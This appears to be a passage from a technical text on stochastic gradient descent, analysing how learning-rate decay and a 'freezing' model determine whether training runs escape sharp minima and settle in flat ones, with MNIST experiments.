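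In the SGD example with batches of 128, the mean escape time m(γ) is 21,000 steps at a learning rate of γ = 0.1 and about 2 × 10²⁵ steps at γ = 0.01, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes escape during training practically impossible. If γ instead falls exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001 over 180 epochs, the chance of escape is 12%, compared with 98% at a constant 0.1. About 98% of that 12% chance comes from the first 18 epochs.

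Decay can thus fix the choice of minimum long before the shares of runs in each valley reach their stationary values. Let every run start in the sharp minimum of the earlier pair, with batches of 192 and γ = 0.1. The stationary share of the flat minimum is 91%, and the deviation from it shrinks by a factor of e every 79 epochs. If γ drops to 0.01 after 60 epochs, the share of runs in the flat minimum stays at

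0.91 · (1 − e^(−60/79)) ≈ 48%,

however long training continues. In Dai and Zhu's terms, such a run never reaches the asymptotic regime.

Escapes continue indefinitely only if the noise fades extremely slowly. If ε falls like c/log t, the escape rate is proportional to t^(−H/c). Escape is certain when c is at least H, because the integral of this rate over all time is infinite. For smaller c the integral is finite, and some runs never escape. Freidlin and Koralov analysed changes on this logarithmic scale in general. They found that exit occurs roughly when the elapsed time reaches the mean exit time for the current conditions. The exit point is the one that is easiest to reach at that moment, which may differ from the easiest one at the start.

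### Freezing at a constant learning rate

The escape rate can also fall because the loss surface changes along SGD's path, as in the freezing model of Yang and colleagues. That model has two parameters. SGD drifts slowly along one, and in the other direction the surface splits into a sharp and a flat valley of equal depth. SGD settles across a valley in at most 0.32 units of time, while the drift takes at least 41.8, so escape rates calculated with the position along the valley held fixed are a reasonable approximation. The escape rate depends on that position, which has not settled.

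The noise is proportional to the curvature, and each valley is a parabola that ends at the ridge between them. Barrier height and curvature then combine into a single distance. If r is the distance from the valley floor to the ridge, the exponent of the escape time is

r²/(2Δ),

where Δ is proportional to γ/M. As SGD drifts, the valleys move apart, r grows and crossings stop. Because the valleys are equally deep, r² is larger in the flat one by a factor R, the ratio of the two curvatures.

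Crossings freeze when escape from the sharp valley becomes slow compared with the change in the surface. Yang and colleagues estimate that the exponent for the sharp valley is then log(√Δ/c), where c depends mainly on how fast the surface changes. The exponent for the flat valley is R times as large, so the odds of ending in the flat valley are about

√R · (√Δ/c)^(R−1).

For R = 4, doubling the noise multiplies these odds by 2.8. The estimate treats c as constant, but the surface changes more slowly later in training, and a smaller c at later freezing times would strengthen the effect. Simulations used 2,000 runs per setting, with half starting in each valley. Stronger noise delayed the last crossing and raised the share of runs that ended in the flat valley.

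Their reference run on MNIST used γ = 0.05 and batches of 50. They ran full-batch descent from different points of the run and measured the similarity of two solutions as the number of test images both misclassified divided by the number at least one misclassified. The freezing time is the earliest point after which this similarity stays above a threshold for every pair. They measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest curvatures.

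Freezing usually happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Stronger noise left the final solutions of repeated runs farther apart, but test accuracy changed little.

It is less certain that SGD crosses barriers before it freezes. Yang and colleagues found barriers on the straight lines between the endpoints of independent runs, but a curved path might avoid them. Similar errors after a certain time could also mean that SGD had slowed down while moving along a single valley.
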